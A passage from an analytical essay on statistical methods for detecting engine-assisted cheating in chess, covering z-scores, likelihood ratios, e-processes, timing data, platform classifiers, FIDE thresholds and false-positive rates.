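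Regan has avoided neural networks. He says he accepted lower sensitivity and less accurate predictions to get a model that he can explain and that is harder to break. An accused player's expert can check a three-parameter formula line by line, which is much harder to do with a network of 79 million parameters.

### Models of one person

If general models miss personal habits, investigators could model the individual player. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) suggests that they could look for departures from human play in general, from the player's own past play, or from both.

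Early attempts to model individual players needed a lot of data. According to Carlson, training Maia further on one player's games raised accuracy by 4–5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the result was often worse than the general model. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games. Their method, Maia4All, needs only 20. They train Maia-2 on a varied group of players with long records, then find the member of that group who most resembles the new player and adjust that member's profile to fit the new player's games. This raises accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%.

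Other gains have been smaller. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that training Maia-2 further on individual players improved average accuracy by 0.5%. In Carlson's tests on players rated above 3000, personal profiles added 0.2 percentage points. Most of these models' predictive accuracy seems to come from the position and the player's rating.

A personal baseline has two other drawbacks in a cheating case. If the player was already using an engine in the earlier games, the model will learn the assisted play as the player's normal style. A junior may have been much weaker a year ago, so a personal model based on games from then can lag behind improvement, just as a rating does.

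### Comparing two explanations

A z-score measures how poorly honest play explains the moves, but not whether engine use would explain them better. A likelihood ratio compares the two explanations by dividing the probability of the observed moves under a model of assisted play by their probability under a model of unaided play. The analyst calculates the ratio for each move and multiplies the results. Maia, its successors and Regan's model can all supply the unaided probabilities.

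Suppose a player makes three moves, with these invented probabilities:

| Move played | Human model | Engine model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An almost forced recapture | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| A quiet move that few people find | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| A common human mistake | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The product is 0.46, so the moves are about twice as probable without an engine as with one. The recapture barely affects the product, while the quiet move changes it a lot. In the Move-Matching z-score, by contrast, every match adds one to the total, whatever the position.

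The result depends on how often the analyst assumes the player consults the engine. The table assumes every move. If the player consults it at random on one move in five, the probability of each move under assistance is 0.2 times the engine model's figure plus 0.8 times the human model's. The three ratios become 1.01, 2.6 and 0.81, and their product is 2.1. The same moves are now more probable with engine use than without it, because a player who gets help only occasionally will still make ordinary mistakes.

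*cheating at chess not again* (2022) points out that Regan's model doesn't depend on identifying which engine the player used, and that a player might consult several. An analyst who prefers likelihood ratios can calculate one for each likely engine and pattern of use, then average them.

Likelihoods can also help distinguish a fast-improving junior from a cheat. A z-score calculated from the official rating can't do this, because improvement and cheating both raise the z-score. In *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan inferred a player's strength from the probability of their moves at different skill levels. An investigator could compare three explanations in the same way: a person playing at the official rating, a person playing several hundred points higher, and a person with an engine. If the second fits best, the rating is probably out of date.

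Another advantage of a likelihood ratio is that officials can update it after every game. If the human model is correct and the analyst fixes both models beforehand, the chance that an honest player's running ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. Averaging across several engines keeps this guarantee. Turk and Polson apply the same result to a different measure of play, and suggest using Regan's model to generate the honest games for comparison. In their simulations of 400 honest players over up to 60 games each, none reached 100.

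But the guarantee fails if the human model is wrong, and small errors compound from move to move. Suppose the model underestimates the probability of an honest player's choice by a factor of 1.04 on every move, which is about the size of the relative error Regan reports for his own model. After 200 moves, these errors alone would multiply the likelihood ratio by about 2,500.

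## Move times, browser behaviour and trained classifiers

The models described so far use moves, positions and ratings. An online platform has more data because the game runs on its own software. In a 2022 talk, Regan listed clicks, changes of window focus and move times among the data that platforms collect. Platforms also have each account's history.

### Time spent on easy and hard moves

People usually play an obvious recapture quickly and spend longer on a difficult position. Someone copying an engine has to enter the opponent's move, wait and read off the reply, which takes about as long for an easy move as for a hard one. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), a paper on measuring skill and detecting cheating, describes the crudest version, in which a cheat plays every move after, say, five seconds.

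Suppose two players, C and D, have the same rating and play the same six moves in the same positions. The times are invented.

| Move | C's time (seconds) | D's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced recapture | 1 | 9 |
| Natural developing move | 4 | 8 |
| Sacrifice that pays off much later | 25 | 10 |
| Quiet defensive move | 18 | 9 |
| Only legal reply to a check | 2 | 9 |
| Routine endgame move | 4 | 9 |
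| Average | 9 | 9 |

C and D have the same match rate, centipawn loss and average time per move, and the same z-score on the full test. But C spent about 22 seconds on each of the two hard moves and 3 on each of the others, while D spent about 9 on every move. The order-sensitive test that Turk and Polson propose wouldn't distinguish them either, because it measures time by move number, not in seconds.

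Six moves are far too few to accuse D. A player may find a sacrifice while the opponent is thinking, or remember it from home preparation, and a slow recapture may be due to a bad connection. An analyst needs a baseline from unaided play for thinking times as well as moves, and it must account for the time left on the player's clock. Allie, the human-like model described earlier, predicts thinking times and could provide one.

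A cheat can also add delays. Random delays would make D's move times less uniform, but wouldn't make D slower on hard moves than on easy ones. To look like C, D would have to judge which moves a person would find hard, which is difficult for a weak player. Nautilus' *The Chess Cheat in the 21st Century* (2022) reports that Chess.com looked at how long Hans Niemann took over difficult moves when it investigated him.

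### Window focus and account history

A website can usually detect when a player switches to another tab or window. One switch is weak evidence of outside help, since people check messages during games. The evidence is stronger if unusually good moves keep following the switches.

Suppose a player normally matches the engine on 45% of moves, but on 17 of the 20 moves made just after a switch. If those positions are no easier than the rest, the expected number of matches is 9, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the z-score is 3.6. This test uses the player's other moves as the baseline, so an out-of-date rating doesn't distort it. Activity logs could allow a similar comparison outside chess.

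A player can consult an engine on a phone without leaving the game window. Chess.com has responded with Proctor, monitoring software that has been mandatory in its prize events since September 2025 and usually requires two cameras. Its *Fair Play Update* for that month reports 24 closures of titled players' accounts, most of them for play outside prize events, and credits Proctor with deterring cheats. That is plausible, but detected cheating could also fall because the remaining cheats hide it better.

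A previous account closure raises the prior probability that a player cheated in new games, but it doesn't show where the moves in those games came from.

### Irwin and Kaladin

Lichess uses two detectors with public code. One of them, *irwin*, learns patterns of cheating, marks cheats and helps moderators assess suspects, according to its documentation. It downloads a player's games, runs Stockfish on them and passes the results to a neural network. The network can't assess anyone until the database holds enough analyzed players to train it, and after that it retrains about once a day.

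*Kaladin* analyses Lichess "insights", which are summary statistics about a player's games. It uses convolutional networks, a type of neural network that detects local patterns in a grid of numbers. Volunteers around the world have checked its output, according to its developers.

Outsiders can't measure how often these programs go wrong from the public code alone. When Kaladin's developers released the project, they erased its earlier history to keep users' data private. In the forum discussion *Anti-cheating*, scchess (2021) complained that Irwin's documentation didn't explain the program's inputs or exactly what it predicts.

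Players can appeal if Lichess marks their accounts, though Lichess' *Appeal* rules out appeals by third parties. According to *Cheating*, a Lichess user's blog post, appeals always go to a different moderator from the one who marked the account, and only about the most senior 10% of moderators handle them.

### Closures and appeals at Chess.com

Chess.com says it keeps its methods secret to stop cheats from reading about them. Its help page *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* says the system uses over 100 gameplay factors and the company also considers behaviour and account data. The system automatically closes an account when the combination looks extremely improbable for an honest player. According to the *Fair Play Update* for March 2026, a report from another player almost always triggers an automatic review.

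The help page says that about 85% of closures involve no human review. *Titled Review Process Explained*, a post by Chess.com's fair-play team, puts the automated share at 90%. Titled players' cases go instead to a committee of eight analysts, who can vote "conclusive cheating", "inconclusive" or "no concern". The account stays open unless the vote for conclusive cheating is unanimous.

Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, including those of 18 titled players, and received about seven times as many reports, according to its monthly update *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). It closed 163,856 accounts in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026) and about 412,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from 314,000 a year earlier (*The Board Report*, 2026). These closures affect a small share of players. In January 2026, Chess.com closed the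 accounts of 0.52% of its active users for cheating, according to that month's *Fair Play Update*.

According to the help page, Chess.com reviewed about 28,000 appeals from January to March 2025 and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. This isn't the false-positive rate, because it leaves out honest players who didn't appeal, and there were only 9% as many appeals as closures. Those who did appeal had to persuade the company that had closed their accounts, without knowing what its system had detected. The low success rate could mean that the system is very accurate or that the appeal process rarely finds mistakes.

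### What 98% accuracy leaves out

Iavich and Kevanishvili, in *Detecting Fair Play Violations in Chess Using Neural Networks* (2024), trained a classifier using 25,000 games by grandmasters, cheats and others. Its inputs included centipawn loss, the time taken for each move, and how far the moves departed from Maia's predictions. They held back a quarter of the data for validation, and the classifier labelled 98% of it correctly.

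The workshop paper excludes "centaur" games, in which a person plays some moves and takes others from an engine. Its result therefore applies to telling human play from engine play, without most of the difficult cases. The paper's text also describes a network with convolutional and recurrent layers trained for 150 rounds, but the printed code has only ordinary, fully connected layers and 10 rounds of training.

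Iavich and Kevanishvili don't report a false-positive rate or the proportions of cheating and honest games. If half of the test games involved cheating, a classifier could reach 98% accuracy by making all its mistakes on honest games, all on cheating games, or an equal number on each. The table applies these three cases to 10,000 players, of whom 200 (2%) cheat and 9,800 are honest.

| Where the mistakes fall | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
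|---|---|---|---|
| All on cheating games | 192 | 0 | 0% |
| Equally on both | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| All on honest games | 200 | 392 | 66% |

The same reported accuracy is possible whether everyone flagged is guilty or two-thirds of them are innocent. If 2% of players cheat, a program that flagged nobody would also be 98% accurate.

### Learning from past bans

Developers need examples of both cheating and honest play to train a classifier. Cheats rarely identify themselves, so past bans are the obvious substitute. But a ban shows only that a platform decided a player had cheated, and some cheats are never caught.

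Suppose that 120 of the 200 cheats copy every move and the other 80 take occasional hints. The platform bans 114 of the first group and 8 of the second, and never bans an honest player. A classifier trained with these bans as labels could score 100% against them and still miss 78 of the 200 cheats. Its training data would label 72 of the 80 players who took hints as honest, so it would learn not to flag players like them. If the platform had also banned some fast-improving juniors by mistake, the classifier would learn to flag similar players.

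The problem gets worse if the classifier's own flags lead to bans that become labels in the next round of training. Human review breaks this loop only if reviewers judge the games independently of the classifier. A moderator who has already seen a score of 99 may find the same quick, strong move more suspicious than one who hasn't. Irwin's daily retraining would let such errors build up easily, but its documentation doesn't cover how Lichess chooses the labels, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

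Researchers who use a platform's data inherit its labels, as Carlson did by relying on Lichess' flags to exclude 1,777 accounts.

Confessions are better labels, though they come mostly from people who have already been caught. Chess.com says it has received hundreds. In one, an unnamed grandmaster admits to using a computer from about move 17 to the end of a game, so an investigator at least knows which moves to treat as assisted. People affected by covert steering couldn't provide even these labels for a classifier, because they don't know that an AI system influenced them.

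### Explainable tests and richer data

Regan prefers a model he can explain, even if it misses some cheats. He also suspects that many designers build a model for one purpose and then don't check it enough against other uses, biased data or fresh samples.

Chess.com argues that too much caution also harms players, because a threshold strict enough to almost never close an honest player's account would let tens of thousands of cheats go on playing. It therefore deliberately accepts some false positives, though it doesn't say how many. The Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai reviewed the algorithms in 2016, and the US Chess Federation endorsed them in 2020 after its own review, but neither review gave the public an error rate.

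The platforms are right that moves alone aren't enough, because no test based only on moves could separate C from D, however good its model. But using richer data doesn't require an opaque classifier. A platform could publish a simple formula comparing thinking time with difficulty, and an accused player's expert could check it line by line, as with Regan's model. Publishing the formula would help cheats adjust their timing, so the platform would lose some detection power. That loss seems worth accepting where a finding can end a career, but it is harder to justify for anonymous accounts that a site closes by the hundred thousand.

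### Combining scores

With Regan's rule for combining independent z-scores, an investigator can add behavioural evidence to the move test without training a classifier. For two equally weighted scores the divisor is √2, because each has a variance of 1 and their sum has a variance of 2. The earlier example of two scores of 3.5 becomes

(3.5 + 3.5) / √2 = 4.95

On the bell curve, about 1 in 4,300 scores is 3.5 or higher, and about 1 in 2.7 million is 4.95 or higher.

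If the two scores are positively correlated among honest players, the second adds less evidence. With a correlation of ρ, the divisor becomes √(2 + 2ρ).

| Correlation between the scores | Combined score | Natural frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 0.2 | 4.52 | 1 in 320,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.04 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 1 in 4,300 |

An investigator who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5 would overstate the rarity of the result by a factor of about 70. Regan illustrates the danger with 100 homes at risk of flooding. If the homes are far apart, they are astronomically unlikely to all flood by chance, but if they stand together, one big storm could flood them all.

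In chess, opening preparation could make the results of the timing and move tests correlated, because a well-prepared player makes strong moves quickly. A timing test that counts fast, strong moves as suspicious would then partly repeat the evidence from the move test. The analyst can estimate the correlation from honest games and use a larger divisor to account for it when combining the two scores.

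Combining two test scores doesn't correct a baseline that is wrong for a particular player. Suppose an honest junior has improved so much that both scores average 1 instead of 0. Even if the scores are otherwise independent, the combined score will average 2/√2, or about 1.4, so adding the second test makes the junior look more suspicious.

The rule also fails if the analyst chooses which scores to combine after seeing them. With 100 independent behavioural measures, an honest player's two highest z-scores will typically be about 2.5 and 2.1. Together they give 3.3, which looks like a 1-in-2,000 event but is normal for the highest two out of 100. Regan makes a similar point with a player who wears green sneakers. Few players wear them, but they have nothing to do with cheating, so counting them as evidence would be selection bias.

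## False positives: from an unusual score to a finding

A z-score measures how rare a performance would be among honest players, but officials need to know how likely it is that a particular player cheated. FIDE uses fixed thresholds to get from one to the other. The chance that a player who crosses a threshold is honest depends partly on facts the z-score doesn't include, such as how many players cheat.

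### FIDE's thresholds

When there is no other evidence, FIDE presumes cheating if a player's overall z-score is above 4.25 in online chess or above 5.00 over the board, and it is then up to the player to rebut the presumption. When there is other evidence, officials may cite a score of 2.50 or more in support of it.

The same numbers appear in FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022). According to FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024), the 2024 revision altered only the wording around them. FIDE's (2026) list of decisions for the period up to September 2026 includes a working group on penalties for fair-play breaches, but no new thresholds.

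Under FIDE's (2021) rules for supervised online events, the Fair Play Commission must normally establish cheating to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, bearing in mind how serious the allegation is. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A player who faces the statistical presumption of cheating has to show only that honest play was more likely than not. FIDE treats the playing site's own verdict as an indication that calls for further investigation, not as proof for either side.

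The "comfortable satisfaction" standard comes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals from many sports. Regan interprets it as 99% to 99.9% confidence in the final decision, and FIDE's regulations use the same range. Regan himself prefers 99.5%, or one wrong decision in 200, which he says is also the standard that the election-results company Decision Desk HQ uses to call US elections. He adds that the required confidence should depend on how serious the consequences are.

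These percentages refer to the chance that the player cheated. A score that only one honest player in 1,000 would reach doesn't give 99.9% confidence, because there may be far more than 1,000 honest players for every cheat.

### From rarity to odds

Suppose a million people play online and 1 in 50 cheats, so there are 20,000 cheaters and 980,000 honest players. About 1 honest player in 94,000 scores above 4.25 by luck, or about 10.5 people. If every cheater also scores above 4.25, the odds that a player flagged for such a score cheated are 20,000 to 10.5, or about 1,900 to 1. If only one cheater in ten scores that high, the odds fall to 2,000 to 10.5, or about 190 to 1.

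In general, the number of flagged cheats is the number of cheats times the detection power, and the number of flagged honest players is the number of honest players times the false-positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives

odds after a flag = odds before it × detection power / false-positive rate

The odds before the flag come from the base rate. A base rate of 1 in 50 means odds of 1 to 49.

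Regan estimates that 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 players cheat online, and 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 cheat in person. The table applies the formula to these estimates.

| Setting and threshold | Base rate | Odds if every cheat exceeds the threshold | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 4.25 | 1 in 50 | 1,900 to 1 | 950 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| Online, 4.25 | 1 in 100 | 950 to 1 | 470 to 1 | 95 to 1 |
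| In person, 5.00 | 1 in 5,000 | 700 to 1 | 350 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| In person, 5.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 350 to 1 | 170 to 1 | 35 to 1 |

Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and 99.9% means 999 to 1. FIDE's regulations give odds of about 1,000 to 1 at the online threshold. That figure is correct if 1 player in 100 cheats and the test detects all of them, or if 1 in 50 cheats and it detects about half.

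In-person chess needs a higher threshold because cheating is much rarer than online. FIDE's *Annex 7.8.2*, an earlier draft, had a single threshold of 4.25. At an in-person base rate of 1 in 10,000, that threshold would give odds of only about 9 to 1 that a flagged player had cheated, even if the test caught every cheat.

The lowest figure in the table, 35 to 1, is about 97% confidence, which is below Regan's range. To reach 99% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the test must catch at least 28% of in-person cheats, and we can't tell from Regan's trials on artificial players whether it does. The base rates are also uncertain because nobody can count the cheats who were never caught, though Regan says the in-person figure fits his experience and broad data.

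The table also describes everyone above a threshold, including people far above it, so the evidence is weaker against a player who only just reaches it. Suppose that cheats' scores, like honest players' scores, have a standard deviation of 1 around their average. A score of exactly 5.00 is then most incriminating if cheats also average 5.00. In that case the score is e^(5²/2), or about 268,000, times more probable for a cheat than for an honest player. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds that the player cheated are 27 to 1. For a score of exactly 4.25 online, with a base rate of 1 in 50, the same calculation gives 170 to 1.

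### What a score of 2.50 adds

About 1 honest player in 161 scores 2.50 or more. For in-person play, where the base rate of cheating is 1 in 10,000, such a score is far too weak to show cheating on its own, but it can greatly strengthen a case that already has other evidence.

Suppose arbiters find a hidden phone on one cheat in five and on one honest player in 10,000 (these figures are invented). Finding a phone then multiplies the odds of cheating by 2,000, which moves them from about 10,000 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 against. If half of all cheats score at least 2.50, and honest players who carry phones don't have unusually high scores, such a score multiplies the odds by about 80, to about 16 to 1 in favour of cheating. That is about 94% confidence, so the two pieces of evidence together still fall short of 99%. But bringing a phone into the playing hall is itself an offence, so officials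 can punish that without proving that the player used it.

Regan discusses a player who had a z-score of 3.29 and wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather. He guesses that at most ten players a year dress like that. Since 1 honest player in 2,000 scores that high, the combination should turn up by chance about once in 200 years. But if officials keep a list of ten such oddities, an honest player with one of them should score that high about once in 20 years.

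### Detection power does matter

Regan argues in his 2022 slides that low detection power doesn't change the odds that a flagged player cheated. In his example, 600 of 30,000 online players cheat, and about one honest player will exceed the threshold of 4.00 by luck. If the test catches every cheat, the odds are 600 to 1. If it catches only 10%, it flags 60 cheats, but Regan reasons that the chance of flagging the one brilliant honest player also falls to one in ten. The ratio is then 60 / 0.1, which is still 600.

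This argument doesn't work for a properly calibrated test. Regan adjusts the model until honest players' scores follow the bell curve, so about one in 30,000 honest players reaches 4.00. If cheats switch from copying every move to taking one hint per game, fewer of them will reach 4.00, but honest players' scores won't change. The test will flag 60 cheats and one honest player, so the odds that a flagged player cheated are 60 to 1.

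Regan's reasoning would be right if the test randomly dropped nine out of ten high scores, from honest players and cheaters alike. Honest players would then reach 4.00 only once in about 300,000 performances, and their scores would no longer match the bell curve.

The mistake is easier to see with the program described earlier, which draws each score at random from the bell curve without using the games. It flags about 1 in 30,000 cheats and the same share of honest players. By Regan's reasoning, a flag from this program would also mean odds of 600 to 1 that the player cheated. But the flag provides no evidence, so the odds stay at 1 to 49.

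FIDE's figure of 1,000 to 1 therefore depends on how many cheaters the test catches. If cheaters learn to use less help, the same threshold will give weaker evidence against the people it flags.

### Testing many players

FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 results each year. One honest player in 30,000 would score 4.00 or more, so about three of those results would reach that score even if every player were honest. A score that looks damning to someone who studies only one player's games is therefore expected a few times a year.

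The 5.00 threshold is much safer. If officials ran the full test on all 100,000 results each year, chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 35 years. Raising the threshold to about 5.2 would cut the risk of any such false alarm in a year from about 3% to 1%. Online, a site that applied FIDE's 4.25 threshold to a million honest accounts would flag about 11 of them every month.

Testing more players doesn't make a flag less reliable, as long as the base rate stays the same. Doubling the number of players doubles the expected numbers of flagged cheats and flagged honest players, so more innocent people face an accusation, but the odds that a flagged player cheated don't change. Regan lists the base rate and the number of players tested as separate reasons to discount a high score, but an official who applied both discounts in full would count the same honest players twice.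 In the example after this list, Regan divides only by the base rate.

Searching for the most striking result raises the false-positive rate. An accuser can look through thousands of games by one prolific player and report only the best run, a problem that arises in the dispute over the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's winning streak. Officials can make a similar mistake if they run the full test on a player because of a high screening score and then treat the two results as independent evidence, even though both tests use the same moves.

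### Testing one player repeatedly

A player may also face many tests over a career. If officials test an honest player after each of 50 tournaments, the chance of at least one score of 2.50 or more is about 27%. Turk and Polson point out that the same problem arises when officials update a test during a tournament but keep the threshold fixed.

FIDE's regulations add to the problem because officials may apply the test to one game, a series of games or several tournaments, with no rule for choosing among them. Ten tournaments contain 55 possible runs of consecutive events, counting single events and the full ten. Testing every run and reporting only the highest score could make a false alarm much more likely, though less than 55 times as likely because the runs overlap.

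The running likelihood ratio described earlier is an e-process, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the analyst checks it. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain e-processes as a betting game. The analyst starts with $1, bets against the claim that the player is honest, and reinvests the money each time. If the claim is true, no bet can have a positive expected profit, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim.

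Take a player rated 2100 who, if honest, has a 50% chance of matching the engine on each move. For every dollar staked, the analyst gets back $1.20 if the player matches and $0.80 if not. The average return with an honest player is

0.5 × $1.20 + 0.5 × $0.80 = $1

These returns are likelihood ratios that compare an assisted player, who matches on 60% of moves, with an honest one, who matches on 50%. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for a match and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for a non-match. After 100 moves, the analyst's dollar becomes 13 cents if there were 50 matches and about $11 if there were 61. The earlier example of 244 matches in 400 moves would turn the dollar into about $15,900.

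The formal definition starts with an e-value, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the player is honest. An e-process is a running series of numbers that keeps this property whenever the analyst stops, provided that the decision to stop depends only on the results so far. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

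For example, suppose the analyst plans to stop at $100 and has probability p of reaching it when the player is honest. The analyst's average final capital is then at least $100 × p. No stopping rule can raise that average above the original $1 in a fair game, so p is at most 1%.

This freedom weakens the analyst's evidence. Capital of $15,900 means the chance of a false alarm was at most 1 in 15,900. An analyst who had decided in advance to test once, after exactly 400 moves, could report a z-score of 4.4, which has a natural frequency of about 1 in 185,000.

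The guarantee depends on reinvesting the money. For example, a $1 bet that pays $100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise pays nothing is fair. But an analyst who puts a new dollar on it after each of 100 tournaments has a 63% chance of winning $100 at least once, so reporting the best result would break the guarantee. An analyst who has to reinvest has a 99% chance of losing everything on the first bet. As Chugg and colleagues explain, a sequence of e-values that are each valid at a fixed time isn't necessarily an e-process.

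Each bet must also be fair given the moves already played. Neighbouring moves are related, so a constant probability of 50% isn't quite right. The analyst could adjust the probability after each move, or place one bet on each game.

Low capital doesn't show that the player is innocent, because the analyst may have bet too cautiously. An analyst who never bets will still have the starting $1 after watching a player copy every move.

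The guarantee applies to one player at a time. With an alarm at $100, up to 1,000 out of 100,000 honest players could eventually set it off. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the group below 1%, the alarm would have to be at $10 million. The base rate also matters. If cheats match on 60% of moves and 1 in-person player in 10,000 cheats, capital of $15,900 gives odds of only 1.6 to 1 that the player is cheating.

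FIDE currently approves only Regan's method, although its regulations allow for others whose results can be expressed as z-scores.

### When the baseline is wrong

Higher thresholds and e-processes protect honest players from being flagged by chance, but they offer much less protection when the baseline underestimates how well a player can be expected to play.

The earlier example of a junior officially rated 1400 with a real strength of 1700 shows how large the effect can be. The table gives the chance that an honest player crosses FIDE's thresholds.

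| Player and number of moves | Average z-score | Chance of exceeding 4.25 | Chance of exceeding 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly rated player, any number | 0 | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Underrated junior, 100 | 1.0 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Underrated junior, 400 | 1.9 | 1 in 107 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Underrated junior, 900 | 2.9 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 56 |

A small number of such players can produce most of the false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 100 honest players is in the same position as the junior after 400 moves, and that the other 99 have correct baselines. For in-person play, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a test that catches every cheat, the odds in favor of cheating after a score above 5.00 fall from 350 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Regan's adjustments for young players' growth should raise the real odds above this, but by how much depends on how many underrated players the adjustments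 miss.

A z-score from a large sample is more vulnerable to an error in the baseline than the same z-score from a small one. A player rated 2100 should match the engine on about 50% of moves. If moves are like coin flips, a z-score of 5.00 over 400 moves, or about 16 games, requires 250 matches, or 62.5%. Regan expects 61% from a player rated 2800, so an out-of-date rating is a poor explanation. Over 3,600 moves, or roughly 144 games, the same score requires only 1,950 matches, or 54.2%. That rate would be normal for someone rated about 2350, so a player who had improved by 250 points since the rating was calculated could reach it honestly.

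FIDE's thresholds don't distinguish between these two cases. A hearing panel should therefore ask for the z-score, the number of extra matches, and the rating at which the score would be ordinary.

### For and against the presumption

The best argument for the presumption is that cheats hide their devices, so the moves are often the only record of the cheating. If officials always needed physical evidence, a careful cheat could keep winning indefinitely. Players also know more than officials about their own training and preparation, so it makes sense to ask them for an explanation. When the baseline is right, very few honest players will ever score above 5.00, and FIDE still has to decide whether to bring a case against those who do.

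When the baseline is wrong, however, the presumption makes the player responsible for finding FIDE's mistake. An underrated junior may be able to point to a coach's records or to strong results under close supervision. A player whose style happens to agree with engines may not know why the score is high, and an honest player who was lucky can point to no cause except chance.

FIDE's regulations give accused players the right to know about the case, submit documents and have someone represent them. Players have no guaranteed access to the model's projections for each move, and each side pays its own costs. A player may therefore need to hire an expert to reproduce a test that FIDE has already run. FIDE also handles presumed cheating through a fast-track procedure, which could leave less time for that work.

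An overconfident score increases the burden on the player. If a panel starts with odds of 350 to 1 that the player cheated, the player needs evidence more than 350 times as probable under honest play as under cheating. If the correct odds are 10 to 1, evidence just over ten times as probable should be enough, so the panel would be requiring evidence 35 times as strong as necessary.

The rule is also somewhat inconsistent with how FIDE treats complaints. FIDE considers a complaint manifestly unfounded if it is based only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. A z-score provides evidence for that assumption, but it still measures how far someone has played above the level expected from their rating, and that rating may be too low.

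Tornelo's *International sports law and chess* argues that officials should presume innocence unless the organiser has defined a strict-liability rule, which penalises a certain score whether or not the player cheated. Its example is removal from an event for a z-score above 4.75 over 100 moves. Players would know the limit beforehand, and officials wouldn't have to call anyone a cheat. But this rule would rely on the same ratings, and spectators would probably still treat a removal as an accusation.

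FIDE's online rules allow an event to disqualify a player without ruling that cheating has been proved, but FIDE wouldn't extend the penalty to in-person chess without more evidence. This is a reasonable compromise for an online tournament, where cheating is more common and the player is disqualified from only one event.

When FIDE seeks to ban a player, it should have to show that the baseline fits that player before the burden of proof shifts to them. FIDE has the model and the training data, so it can show this much more easily than the player can disprove it. It could repeat the test with the player's highest plausible rating and give the player the projections for every move. If a junior's score falls from 5.1 to 2.7 when the assumed rating rises by 250 points, the burden should stay with FIDE.

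## Selective help and deliberately weakened play

Move-based tests are most likely to catch players who copy an engine most of the time. A player who takes selective help, using a computer for only a few decisions, leaves much less evidence and may still gain a lot.

In 2020, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* claimed that detection software copes "very well" with players who switch between an engine and their own judgement. Regan has been more cautious about his own test. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013) he acknowledged that critics faulted it for missing help on a few critical moves. According to Time, he accepts that someone who cheats once or twice a game could gain an advantage without triggering the test.

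### What one or two moves are worth

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, the computer scientist Daniel Keren measured that advantage. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a third copy, set to 3190, could replace a few of White's moves. Each result is an average over a million games.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random point | 0.512 |
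| Up to five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-placed move | 0.705 |
| Up to two well-placed moves | 0.822 |

Helping a weaker engine on one randomly chosen move has almost no effect, probably because its own move is nearly as good in most positions. Help on one well-chosen move improves its results more than help on five random ones. By the Elo formula, help on one well-chosen move adds about 140 rating points, and help on two adds about 255.

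People would probably gain less, because they are worse at winning from good positions. Keren compared the engine games with games between people rated about 1500 on Lichess. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. Keren subtracted a typical gap of 0.08 between the two groups and estimated that one well-placed move would give a person an average score of 0.63, a gain of a little over 80 points. The correction is rough because the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. Keren also tested only one rating level, and grandmasters would find many of the helpful moves on their own.

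People may also play worse because they are cheating. To produce games for the survey described earlier, Smerdon and his student Jordan von Hippel ran a private online tournament with eight players and 56 games. As von Hippel explains in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, they told some players before a game that they would receive engine suggestions during it. Players could earn prize money by winning, exposing cheats and avoiding exposure themselves.

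The engine's suggestions improved the assisted players' games, but these players did worse than usual on their other moves. *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* reports that Smerdon attributes this to distraction and some guilt. Neither factor affected Keren's engines. Eight players is a very small sample, though, and Smerdon allows that cheats may improve with practice.

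### How many assisted moves a test can detect

One assisted move can add at most one match to a player's count of engine matches. Suppose a player rated about 1500 plays 16 games with 25 counted moves each, and would match the engine on 40% of those moves without help. The expected total without help is 160 matches, with a standard deviation of 9.8. One assisted move per game adds at most 16 matches, so the z-score will average no more than 1.6. At most about 1 in 230 players cheating this way would exceed FIDE's online threshold of 4.25. The test based on centipawn loss may do somewhat better, because a hint that prevents a blunder removes a large loss.

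Lowering the threshold enough to catch most of these cheats would flag even more of the honest juniors whose ratings are 300 points too low, because those juniors average 1.9 over the same number of moves.

Turk and Polson simulated the effect of increasing the number of assisted moves. Each match had 40 games, with 40 analyzed moves per player in each game. A running e-process triggered an alarm when it reached 100.

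| Assisted moves per game | Detection power over 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Near zero |
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

Nobody appears to have measured the benefit of selective help and the power to detect it in the same games. Keren didn't run a detector, and Turk and Polson didn't calculate how many more games their simulated cheats would win. But if both sets of results are roughly right, help on two moves a game can turn an even contest into a very one-sided one, and even help on five moves a game is almost undetectable over 40 games.

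### Why totals miss the timing of good moves

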